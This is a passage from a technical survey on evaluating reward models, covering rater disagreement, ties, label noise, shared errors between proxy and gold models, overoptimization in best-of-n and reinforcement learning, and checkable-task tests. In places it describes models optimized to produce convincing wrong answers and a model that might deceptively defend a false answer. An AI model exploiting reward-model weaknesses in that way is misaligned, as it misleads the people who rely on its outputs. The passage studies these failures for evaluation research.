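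The critique is less damaging to the evidence about raters. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, in which raters with full access to the passages accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers even before training. The faulty setup also resembles a situation evaluators have reason to fear, in which a reward model cannot distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones and rewards whatever sounds convincing. Still, the raters worked under time pressure and the language models were small (about 7 billion parameters), so the percentages don't apply to careful experts judging current models.

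### Equally good responses

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked experts to rank long reports that six AI research systems wrote on computer science questions. Two experts agreed 73.1% of the time when comparing reports from the best and worst systems, but only 55.3% of the time when comparing reports from the two best.

Experts could declare a tie, and if one did while the other chose a winner, the pair counted as a disagreement. Across all six systems, agreement was 55.0%. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit for these pairs would raise it to 82.9%, but half credit could recover at most half of the missing 45 points, so the figure appears to reflect full credit. If so, experts chose opposite winners in only about 17% of pairs, and in another 28% one expert declared a tie while the other chose a winner.

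If raters must pick a winner in every pair, ties between equally good responses lower a reward model's measured accuracy even when it makes no mistakes. Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of pairs that have a better response, but half of the test pairs are ties that raters settle at random. The model will match the rater on half of the ties, so its measured accuracy will be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. If ties are more common among the highest-scoring responses, measured accuracy will be lower there even if the model is just as good at picking the better response when there is one.

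Ties can also reveal a fault that does not show up in ordinary accuracy. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses. For example, the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several right answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles. One popular reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave the wrong answer Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

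Viswanathan and colleagues replace accuracy with two measures, both of which ignore score gaps smaller than a tolerance ε:

discriminative ability = P(r(A) > r(B) + ε, given that A is better than B)

specificity = P(|r(A) − r(B)| ≤ ε, given that A and B are equally good).

Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. The Ties questions in RewardBench 2 measure it only indirectly, because a reward model can strongly favor some right answers over others and still get full marks, as long as the spread among the right answers' scores is smaller than the gap between them and the wrong answers' scores.

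Viswanathan and colleagues applied their own measures to these questions and found that four leading reward models had discriminative abilities of 93% to 99% but specificities of only 35% to 45%. They set the tolerance at a tenth of the spread of scores for each prompt and assumed that all wrong answers to a question are equally bad. That assumption may make the models look more oversensitive than they are.

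Favoring one right answer over another is harmless if a developer only wants a right answer, but it can do harm in reinforcement learning because the language model learns from any score difference it finds. In one experiment, 20% of the reward model's training comparisons favored cautious over confident wording in equally correct responses. A language model trained with that reward model first got better at its main task, following instructions, and then got worse as it filled its responses with words like "possibly." The researchers largely prevented this by grouping similar scores and giving each group a single value.

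### Readers who want different things

The clearest evidence that people disagree about what makes a response good comes from fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a model trained for extended reasoning, such as GPT-5, and the other came from a counterpart without that training, such as GPT-4o. The students judged overall preference and five qualities, including empathy and narrative complexity. Averaged over these six judgments, two readers agreed 53.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

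Raw agreement can make ratings look more reliable than they are, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains. A common correction is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The readers scored 0.07 on a closely related measure. An earlier study with the same list of qualities got more reliable ratings, but its stories ranged from human writing to the output of much weaker models.

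The researchers argue that the readers were not choosing at random. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in only 37%. For six of the seven readers, overall preference closely followed at least one of the five qualities, and which quality mattered most varied from reader to reader. This suggests that the readers had different values but doesn't prove it, because someone who picks a favorite arbitrarily and then praises its empathy would produce a similar pattern. The readers also couldn't declare a tie, so some of their choices may reflect indifference. Asking them to judge the same stories again would have helped distinguish these explanations.

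An AI judge does not solve the problem. The researchers built one that matched human ratings fairly well on the earlier stories, but it preferred the reasoning model in 98.3% of the new pairs. People chose that model in 55.2% of their votes, so relying on the judge would make an unresolved question of taste look settled.

Agreement can be higher than this even when responses are close in quality. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts compare the two best of several AI-written research reports on each topic. Across 5,651 pairs, two experts agreed 71.4% of the time (a score of 0.43 after correcting for chance), and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

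Hwang and colleagues told their experts to use their own preferences. Lv and colleagues gave theirs an order of priorities for hard cases, with answering the question ahead of completeness and style, and required them to match the researchers' own labels on at least 80% of practice pairs before starting. Such training probably raises agreement, which is useful if the evaluator can defend the standard. But the agreement then partly shows how well the experts learned the standard, and it doesn't show whether the standard is right.

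### What noisy labels do to measured accuracy

Suppose every pair has a better response, a reward model picks it with probability a, and a label is wrong with probability e. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the reward model and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong:

observed agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

At e = 0.35, a reward model that is right 90% of the time will match the labels 62% of the time, and one that is right 70% of the time will match them 56% of the time. The noise shrinks a 20-point difference in accuracy to six points. Even a perfect reward model would match the labels only 65% of the time.

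An error rate of 35% is plausible. Two raters who err independently at rate e agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 54.5% at e = 0.35, close to the story readers' agreement rate. The 71.4% agreement among Lv and colleagues' experts would correspond to an error rate of about 17%.

An evaluator who knows e can calculate the true accuracy as a = (observed agreement − e) / (1 − 2e), but this requires many more labels than if the labels were perfect. To distinguish accuracies of 90% and 70% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 60 pairs for each with perfect labels and about 1,050 with labels that are wrong 35% of the time. The correction is also sensitive to e. If the evaluator assumes e is 0.35 when it is really 0.30, they will interpret an observed agreement of 62% as an accuracy of 90% when the true accuracy is 80%.

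How well a reward model could do also depends on why the experts disagree. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for models trained on their labels. That would be right if 57% of the pairs were real ties that the experts settled at random, and they always agreed on the rest. If instead every pair has a better report and each expert independently misses it 17% of the time, the majority of three experts would be wrong only 8% of the time, and a perfect model could match the majority on 92% of pairs. James also warns against treating agreement between raters as a hard limit on model performance.

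### When the labels and the reward model make the same mistakes

Independent noise makes a reward model look worse than it is, but shared errors can make it look better. If c is the probability that the reward model and the label are both wrong about a pair, then

observed agreement = 1 − (1 − a) − e + 2c.

If the errors are independent, c equals (1 − a)e and this reduces to the earlier formula. The table keeps the label error rate at 35% and changes only how often the label repeats the reward model's mistakes.

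| True accuracy | Independent errors | Label repeats two-thirds of the model's mistakes | Label repeats all of the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 56% | 75% | 95% |

When the labels repeat two-thirds or more of the mistakes, the worse reward model gets the higher score. More labels of the same kind would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

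A reward model and the raters who check it are likely to share errors, because the model learns from judgments much like theirs. Wen and colleagues' programming reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. Actual correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. The researchers designed the reward to resemble their raters, but training a reward model on preferences has the same aim.

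### More time, expertise and raters

More time should help raters find hidden flaws. Wen and colleagues' raters used their full three minutes on the passages, and readers without a time limit had established the right answers. But the experiment did not vary the limit, so it doesn't show how much extra time would have helped. More time is unlikely to help when two responses are equally good. Hwang and colleagues' experts spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three reports and still disagreed about nearly half the pairs.

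Expert judgments also take a lot of time. Lv and colleagues encouraged their experts to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. At that rate, judging 1,050 pairs once would take 175 to 260 hours, and that would cover only one reward model in one range of scores.

In a study by Hwang and colleagues, experts' overall preferences matched an AI judge's on 65% of pairs when the questions were near their field, but on 57% when the experts had written the questions about topics they knew intimately. When they reviewed cases where the judge disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant, they adopted its view more often on the less familiar questions. The study had only five experts and no known answers, so it doesn't show who was right. But it suggests that people outside their specialty are more likely to repeat an AI judge's errors, which makes them a poor check on a reward model with similar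 weaknesses.

Taking a majority vote among several raters reduces the effect of mistakes they make independently. If each rater is wrong 35% of the time, the majority of seven will be wrong 20% of the time, and reward models with accuracies of 90% and 70% will agree with the majority 74% and 62% of the time. That gap is 12 points, compared with six for a single rater, at seven times the cost. But if all seven raters miss the same flaw, they will all choose the wrong response. And if they value different things, the result will depend on which seven the evaluator recruited, so how the votes split is more informative than which response won.

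More specific questions can leave less room for differences in taste. Hwang and colleagues asked 15 researchers whether particular citations supported particular claims. The researchers and the AI judge agreed 75% of the time, compared with about 52% for experts' overall preferences between reports. When they disagreed over whether a claim had full support, the AI judge was usually more lenient. A report can have perfect citations and still be unhelpful, so these questions measure only part of its quality.

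### Help from AI

An AI assistant can criticize a response, write tests for it, break it into smaller parts or argue one side of a debate about it. Wen and colleagues reviewed these methods in 2024 and found that most studies had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most among high-scoring responses.

More recent evidence suggests that people also have trouble checking the assistant. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI system that evaluates teaching videos, then had experts review it. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They often recognized a problem without changing their own rating of the video. Their degree of agreement was more informative than a yes or no, since they gave a planted error a lower agreement rating than a correct output 77% of the time. Evaluators should therefore record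 raters' confidence as well as their choices.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people without access to outside sources checked a language model's claims by questioning it, and took a median of seven minutes on each question. The most successful participant held long exchanges that led the model to reconsider its first answer. When a language model imitated this approach, it reached 84.9% accuracy. The researchers warn that the approach may fail against a model that consistently defends a false answer, whether it is mistaken or deceptive.

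Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the ones that survive optimization. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that looks for signs of bad behavior in a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but little better than chance on the wrong programs from the model Wen's team had trained. To find out whether AI assistance helps raters judge the responses with the highest proxy scores, an evaluator would have to test assisted raters on those responses, using tasks where the right answers are already known.

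## What does a synthetic gold model measure?

A researcher who cannot get trustworthy human labels for the highest-scoring responses can treat the scores of another model, called the gold model, as true quality. The gold model can score any response, however extreme, at almost no cost. But the experiment then measures how far the proxy reward model departs from the gold model, so it doesn't capture any difference between the gold model and human judgment.

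### A target with a known value at every score

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Gao and colleagues had a language model write pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, scored both responses, and the researchers always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

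They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the starting model's average gold score set to zero, two simple curves fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

The constant α describes the early gains and β how quickly they disappear. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the gold score peaked at n = 19, for example, best-of-8,100 would be no better than a random response according to the curve.

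Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where its predictions held. That test would be impractical with human labels, because judging 60,000 responses to a single prompt at one minute each would take 1,000 hours.

Because the gold model stays fixed, the experiment can also show what makes a proxy diverge from it sooner. Larger proxies did better, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so its effect was similar to early stopping. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

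The setup leaves out the gap between labels and what people want, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may not transfer to real settings because reward models' judgments are substantially correlated with one another. All the reward models in the experiment used the GPT-3 architecture, so the gold model's judgments may have been easier for the proxies to learn than human judgments.

A small extension of the earlier worked example shows the effect the missing gap can have. Suppose true quality has variance 1, the gold score equals true quality plus an independent error of variance 1, and the proxy learns from the gold model. All three quantities are normally distributed with mean zero. The table describes responses with a proxy score of +3.

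| Proxy | Mean gold score | Mean true quality | Overstatement measured against gold | Actual overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score plus a new error of variance 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Exact copy of the gold model | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The experiment would detect half of the overstatement in the first case and none in the second. This gold model would still pick the better of two random responses 75% of the time, which is fairly good by ordinary standards. Selecting responses by proxy score also selects for the gold model's mistakes, because the proxy has learned them.

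### Similar agreement, different overoptimization

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that the synthetic design has become widely accepted because human labels cost too much. It also notes that model-based judgments tend to be more consistent than human ones. This difference can determine whether an experiment finds overoptimization.

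The evidence comes from Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, who built a simulator in which language models stand in for crowdworkers. They also paid crowdworkers to make real comparisons, so they could run the same training methods on both kinds of label. The simulated judgments matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, and another person's judgments matched it 66% of the time. (The paper attributes the 65% to a single GPT-4 judge in one place and to a pool of 13 simulated judges in another.)

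When Dubois and colleagues optimized against a reward model trained on human comparisons, people's approval of the responses rose and then fell. When a single GPT-4 judge both supplied the training labels and evaluated the results, the judge's approval kept rising. The judge rated best-of-1,024 much better than PPO, but people ranked PPO higher. They preferred the PPO model's responses to a reference model's 55% of the time, compared with 51% for best-of-1,024.

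The researchers reproduced the fall by using the pool of 13 judges, which combined three language models with various prompts, and by flipping 25% of the training labels at random. They measured inconsistency by how often one judgment differs from the majority of three others.

| Source of training labels | Inconsistency | Did approval eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 35% | Yes |
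| One GPT-4 judge | 10% | No |
| Pool of 13 judges | 26% | No |
| Pool of 13 judges, 25% of labels flipped | 43% | Yes |

Most of the effect came from flipping labels. Variety among the judges was not enough to produce overoptimization by itself, while a single GPT-4 judge with flipped labels seemed to produce some. The researchers tried several flip rates and chose 25% because it was the lowest that made approval fall; 17.5% did not. The simulator therefore resembles the human results partly because the flip rate was tuned.

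Random flips don't change which response the gold model's labels favor on average, but they make its preferences harder to learn. Flipping a quarter of the labels halves the average signal in each comparison, so a proxy needs roughly four times as many comparisons to learn the target equally well. Gao and colleagues found overoptimization without label noise, so noise isn't necessary for it. Some of their proxies were thousands of times smaller than the gold model, which also limited how well they could learn it.

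### What average agreement leaves out

The 65% and 66% figures may reflect different kinds of disagreement. A crowdworker who disagrees with the majority may be inconsistent, and a proxy cannot learn mistakes that have no pattern. The single GPT-4 judge rarely contradicted itself, so its disagreements with people were mostly stable differences in preference. A proxy can learn those preferences, and optimization will then push the language model toward them.

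Average agreement is also a poor measure of how well a gold model judges the highest-scoring responses, for the same reason that average accuracy is. Only 2% of random pairs contain a response from the top 1%. If a gold model agrees with people on 16% of those pairs and 66% of all others, its overall agreement will still be 65%. An evaluator comparing that figure with the 66% agreement between people would see nothing wrong, even though the gold model usually disagrees with people about the responses that best-of-n mostly selects.

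Another problem is that researchers usually check a gold model's agreement with people before optimization but rely on the model afterward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to rate stories from language models that they were optimizing against smaller AI judges. They state that the 79% does not establish agreement with people on those stories.

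In their main finding, judges that reasoned before answering matched the gold model's verdicts on Reddit stories more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight comparisons, training with the immediate-answer judges produced language models that the gold model rated higher at their peak. The language model trained with one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501. The one trained with the corresponding immediate-answer judge reached 961.

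This could mean that the immediate-answer judges give better training signals. However, the gold model was also an immediate-answer judge trained by the same method, and all the judges came from the same model family. The immediate-answer judges may have shared more of the gold model's quirks, which would raise the gold ratings without improving the stories. A limited follow-up by Raychev and colleagues with a different AI judge was inconclusive.

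### Accuracy among better and worse responses

Zhang and colleagues, whose theorem gives errors among the highest scores the most weight, also tried to measure accuracy among those scores. Their reward model scores each response against a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. The score is the weighted share of criteria the response meets. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from the prompt alone, then compared pairs of responses from other models and added criteria that distinguished them. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" pairs from a wider range of strong models.

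The table shows how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own choice between two responses, using 1,000 prompts.

| Rubric | High-reward pairs | Low-reward pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with 4 great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

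Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing great responses makes the reward model more accurate where accuracy matters most. The rise from 40.3% to 49.2% is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, and it is larger than any change among the low-reward pairs. The 1.3-point difference between the last two rubrics on high-reward pairs could easily be due to chance.

The labels "high-reward" and "low-reward" refer to which model wrote the responses. Both responses in a high-reward pair came from Qwen3-8B, and both in a low-reward pair came from Qwen3-8B-Base, the weaker model that the researchers went on to train. Qwen3-8B's responses are much better on average, since the untrained base model won only about 5% of head-to-head comparisons on general prompts. But the high-reward pairs contain ordinary responses from a better model, not the top 1% by proxy score, and these may differ from the base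 model's best responses in style as well as quality.

Ties complicate the comparison further, because the researchers counted them as errors. Two strong responses can satisfy the same criteria and get equal scores. If the rubrics were right on 70% of untied pairs in both groups, the initial rubric's results would imply that 42% of the high-reward pairs were tied, compared with 5% of the low-reward pairs. In that case, giving half credit for ties would shrink the gap in accuracy from 26 points to about 7. The whole improvement to 49.2% could come from a drop in ties to 30%, with no change in accuracy on untied pairs.

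A tie is still a failure, because it gives reinforcement learning no signal about which response is better. But it does less damage than a confident preference for the worse response, which can lead training in the wrong direction. Reporting the share of ties separately would have shown which problem the refinements fixed.

GPT-4.1 also both wrote the rubrics and judged whether they were right. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that a mismatch between two sources of preferences would not confuse the comparison. That is reasonable for testing which refinement method best captures a given target, but it allows a preference peculiar to GPT-4.1 to enter the rubric and then count as accuracy. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured a related bias, in which an AI judge favors models trained on text from models related to the judge. The bias score was 19.3% when the text came from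 a model descended from the judge, 8.9% when it came from another model in the same series and 2.8% when the series was different. GPT-4.1 supplied criteria rather than training text, so those percentages don't apply directly here.

Some evidence suggests that the refinements captured more than GPT-4.1's preferences. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, the trained model scored 0.300 with the initial rubrics and 0.351 with the great and diverse ones. This result supports the training method but does not show how accurate the rubrics were by human standards on either group of pairs.

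### Letting each model take a turn as gold

Changing the gold model is one way to test whether a result depends on it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* uses ten reward models trained from Llama-3-8B, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. Each model served as gold in turn, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations.

For each combination, they optimized one language model against the proxy and another against the gold model. If optimizing against the gold model raises the gold score by 2 points and optimizing against the proxy raises it by 1.5, the proxy has achieved 75% of the available gain. The shortfall is the regret from using the proxy. The proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. These correlations are useful, but proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different shares of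 the gain.

The researchers also sorted responses by gold score to see which test pairs were most informative. Accuracy best predicted the result of best-of-n when the pairs compared a middling response with a poor one, and the result of PPO when they compared a high-ranking response with a middling one. The researchers attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the language model further up the range. A gold model makes it easy to sort by true quality because its scores have no error when they define the target.

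Changing the gold model also changed whether overoptimization appeared. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell for any proxy, even under the strongest best-of-n selection tested, but when it was trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold score fell for nearly all of them. A researcher who used only one of these gold models would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one it was.

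However, the ten models were much more alike than a reward model and a person are. They shared a base model and training prompts and differed only in the flipped labels, so a blind spot from the base model would affect all ten and never appear as an error. The 90 combinations are also far from 90 independent experiments. A stronger test would rotate among gold models with different base models and training data, provided those models make different mistakes.

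### How many mistakes do AI judges share?

Models from different companies share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Several 2026 studies have since measured shared errors among models used as judges.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of responses with known preferences. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. When one was wrong, another was therefore also wrong about 60% of the time.

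Suppose an evaluator used one of these judges as the proxy and another as gold, with each wrong on 8% of pairs. The gold model would repeat about 60% of the proxy's mistakes, so comparing the two would not reveal them. The two would disagree on about 6% of pairs, and the gold model would be wrong in half of those cases. Counting disagreements would give a plausible error rate, but the evaluator would miss most of the proxy's mistakes and try to correct judgments that were already right.

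Some of the measured correlation may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. If 3% of the reference labels were wrong, three judges that each made independent errors 5% of the time would appear to share a mistake whenever they all correctly rejected a bad label, and their measured error correlation would be 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed their results for a group of weaker judges. That is less reassuring about the leading models, which make so few mistakes that a few bad labels could account for a large share of them.

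Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used items with 100 human labels each, which makes a wrong reference label less likely. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To express shared error as a number of independent judges, Kohli used the formula

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation],

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost always. The majority of the nine scored 72.0%, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%.

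More judges of the same kind add little. Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, examined a panel of 32 on similar tasks, and a measure based on right and wrong answers gave about two effective votes. Other measures gave between 2.3 and 6.5, depending on whether the aim was to match the spread of human opinion or to describe how varied the judges' errors were. A low count is a useful warning that judges share errors, but the exact number depends on the panel's purpose.

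Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialized decision models made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Overly literal reading, shared training and disagreement among the human raters could each contribute, but the study could not separate these causes.

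Agreement between models can also make unreliable labels look sound. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, asked people and models to judge whether later research had answered 90 scientific questions. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.17 between two people, 0.60 between leading models, and 0.17 to 0.26 between the models and a professional annotator. Checking models only against each other would have made the labels look about three times as reliable as they were.

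Weaker models make more independent errors but are less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading judges and small open-weight ones, but the small judges were right on just 66% of pairs. If a small judge served as the gold model, fewer of a leading model's mistakes would go undetected, but the judge would add many of its own. All these studies used ordinary test items. Among responses that a proxy has selected for high scores, a gold model with the same weaknesses as the proxy would tend to overrate the same responses, so shared error could be worse there than the averages suggest.

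### Which claims about the tails hold up

A gold model can show how a proxy diverges from a known target. A researcher can select the top 0.01% of responses by proxy score and check their gold scores to see whether the calibration curve falls. The same method works for the lowest proxy scores and for responses at either extreme of gold quality. Because the gold model can score any response, a researcher can also compare proxy sizes, training sets and optimization methods, or test whether a proposed warning sign, such as disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, appears before the gold score drops. These conclusions are stronger if they hold for several gold models that differ in more than their label noise.

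A gold model cannot show how large the proxy's error is relative to human judgments, in either tail. In the worked example, the proxy overstated quality by 2 at a score of +3, but the gold model revealed only 1 of that, and more gold labels would not have revealed the rest. The measured error cannot be used as a minimum either. If the proxy learned from human labels and the gold model has biases of its own, the gold model's mistakes will count against the proxy and may make its error look larger than it is. The value of n at which quality peaks is just as uncertain, because changing the gold model made the fall in quality appear or disappear in both *AlpacaFarm* and the experiment with ten rotating models.

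Human ratings can take the gold model's place, but so far only under very mild selection. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used datasets in which several people had rated each item. In most of their tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the average of the others' as gold. From 30% of the items, they forecast how much human-rated quality would improve on the rest as they gave more weight to items with high proxy scores:

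gain ≈ A√KL + B × KL.

A measures how closely the proxy tracks the human ratings, and a negative B means the gains are starting to level off. The formula has the same form as the best-of-n curve Gao and colleagues fitted, with α as A and −β as B. The forecasts had smaller errors than forecasts without B. But Choi and colleagues derived their formula for small amounts of optimization, checked it only up to a KL divergence of 0.10 and made no forecasts beyond that. Best-of-2 already has a KL divergence of 0.19, and best-of-60,000 has a KL divergence of about 10.

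## Can tasks with checkable answers supply the missing labels?

A checkable task is one whose answers a program can mark right or wrong, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a coding problem with tests. Marking costs almost nothing, so an evaluator can label thousands of responses to the same problem, including the ones the reward model scores highest. The marks don't come from a model trained on human preferences, so they are less likely than a gold model's scores to repeat the reward model's mistakes. But they measure only correctness and are available only for checkable tasks.

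### From marked responses to a curve

The evaluator samples many responses to each problem, sorts them by reward model score, and checks whether each answer is correct. The share of correct answers at each rank across problems estimates the calibration curve. If that share falls near the top ranks, strong enough selection for high scores will return more wrong answers.

The same pool shows how well best-of-n works for every n up to the size of the pool. If each problem has K responses, ranked from 1 (lowest score) to K (highest), the response with rank j wins best-of-n with probability

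C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula counts the draws in which the other n − 1 responses all rank below j. Suppose a problem has four responses, which from lowest to highest score are wrong, right, right and wrong. Best-of-1 and best-of-2 are each right 50% of the time, best-of-3 is right 25% of the time, and best-of-4 is always wrong.

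### Few failures in mathematics

Gui and colleagues used this design with large pools of answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition math problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Four reward models scored every answer, once with the question and once without it.

When the reward models were given the question, none of the eight curves fell by a statistically significant amount before n reached 256. The largest apparent drop was 0.7 percentage points. The one clear failure occurred when a reward model called Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without their questions. Accuracy peaked at about n = 4 and had fallen by 6 points at n = 256. The top 1% of answers by score were right 3.1 points less often than the average answer, whereas the top 1% were right 5.4 points more often than average when the model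 was given the questions.

A further test suggests that the layout of the input caused the failure, not the missing question. In the failing version, the answer itself had been in the user's message, a layout the reward model was not built to score. When Gui and colleagues kept the usual layout of a user's message followed by a reply, and put the words "[Question omitted]" where the question had been, the top 1% were 4.9 points better than average again.

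Part of the 3.1-point shortfall may also reflect unfinished or badly formatted answers. The marking program looked for a final answer in a box, and in the failing version the top 1% of answers lacked a box 2.6 points more often than the rest.

### Six failures, all in code

Gui and colleagues then used PPE, the benchmark from Frick and colleagues that has 32 responses per prompt. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks (mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and following precise instructions), for a total of 65 task-model pairs.

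Each prompt had only 32 responses, too few to isolate the top 1%. The researchers used the four highest-scoring responses to each prompt, so "the top" here means the top eighth. A fault confined to the top 1% of scores would affect only 8% of those responses.

In 59 of the 65 pairs, the top eighth was right more often than the average response. The six exceptions all involved programming.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Top eighth compared with average | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 |
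|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

A best n of 1 means that a developer would do better to pick a program at random than to use the reward model. The ranking accuracies show that the reward models also failed below the top scores. Four of the six scored wrong programs above right ones more often than not, and the other two were barely better than chance.

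The researchers also tested whether a developer can use a bad top eighth to decide when to limit n. For each pair, they measured the top eighth on half of the prompts. If it was worse than average, they chose the n that worked best on that half and tried it on the other half. Swapping the halves gave 130 tests, and the limit clearly helped in nine of them. Across the six failing pairs, limiting n raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32.

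A predictor's AUC here is the chance that it gives a higher risk rating to a randomly chosen case where the limit helped than to a randomly chosen one where it didn't. The top-eighth measure had an AUC of 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy had 0.972. With only nine positive cases, that difference could easily be chance. A measure of how the highest scores are spread out, which needs no marks, did worse than guessing, at 0.355.

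The reward models that failed at the top were also poor everywhere else, so these results don't show that checking the top finds faults that ordinary accuracy misses. A simulation by Gui and colleagues shows that a reward model can have high ordinary accuracy and still fail at the top. When the errors were widest for the worst responses, one simulated reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet quality fell once n passed 32. Nobody has found so clear a case among the real reward models in these experiments.

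The wrong programs in the top eighth looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, slightly more likely to be valid Python, and more likely to have an explanation outside the code. They were less likely to include examples or checks of their own output. These are only correlations, but a hurried human reviewer might well make the same mistakes.

The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B's top eighth of programs was 13.0 points better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the programs and 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. Results for the other five failing reward models also switched between better and worse than average depending on the language model. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the test whenever the language model changes, and it changes continually during reinforcement learning.

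### How the shape of the errors decides the outcome

Gui and colleagues' theory helps explain why results keep improving as n grows with some reward models but start to get worse with others. Suppose half of all answers are right. Right answers have quality 1, wrong answers have quality 0, and the reward model's score is the quality plus a random error. A score of 5 then comes either from a right answer with an error of 4 or from a wrong answer with an error of 5. The odds that the answer is right are the probability density of an error of 4 divided by that of an error of 5.

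The table shows the chance that an answer is right for three common error distributions, each with a scale of 1. The heavy-tailed one is a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 73% | 55% |

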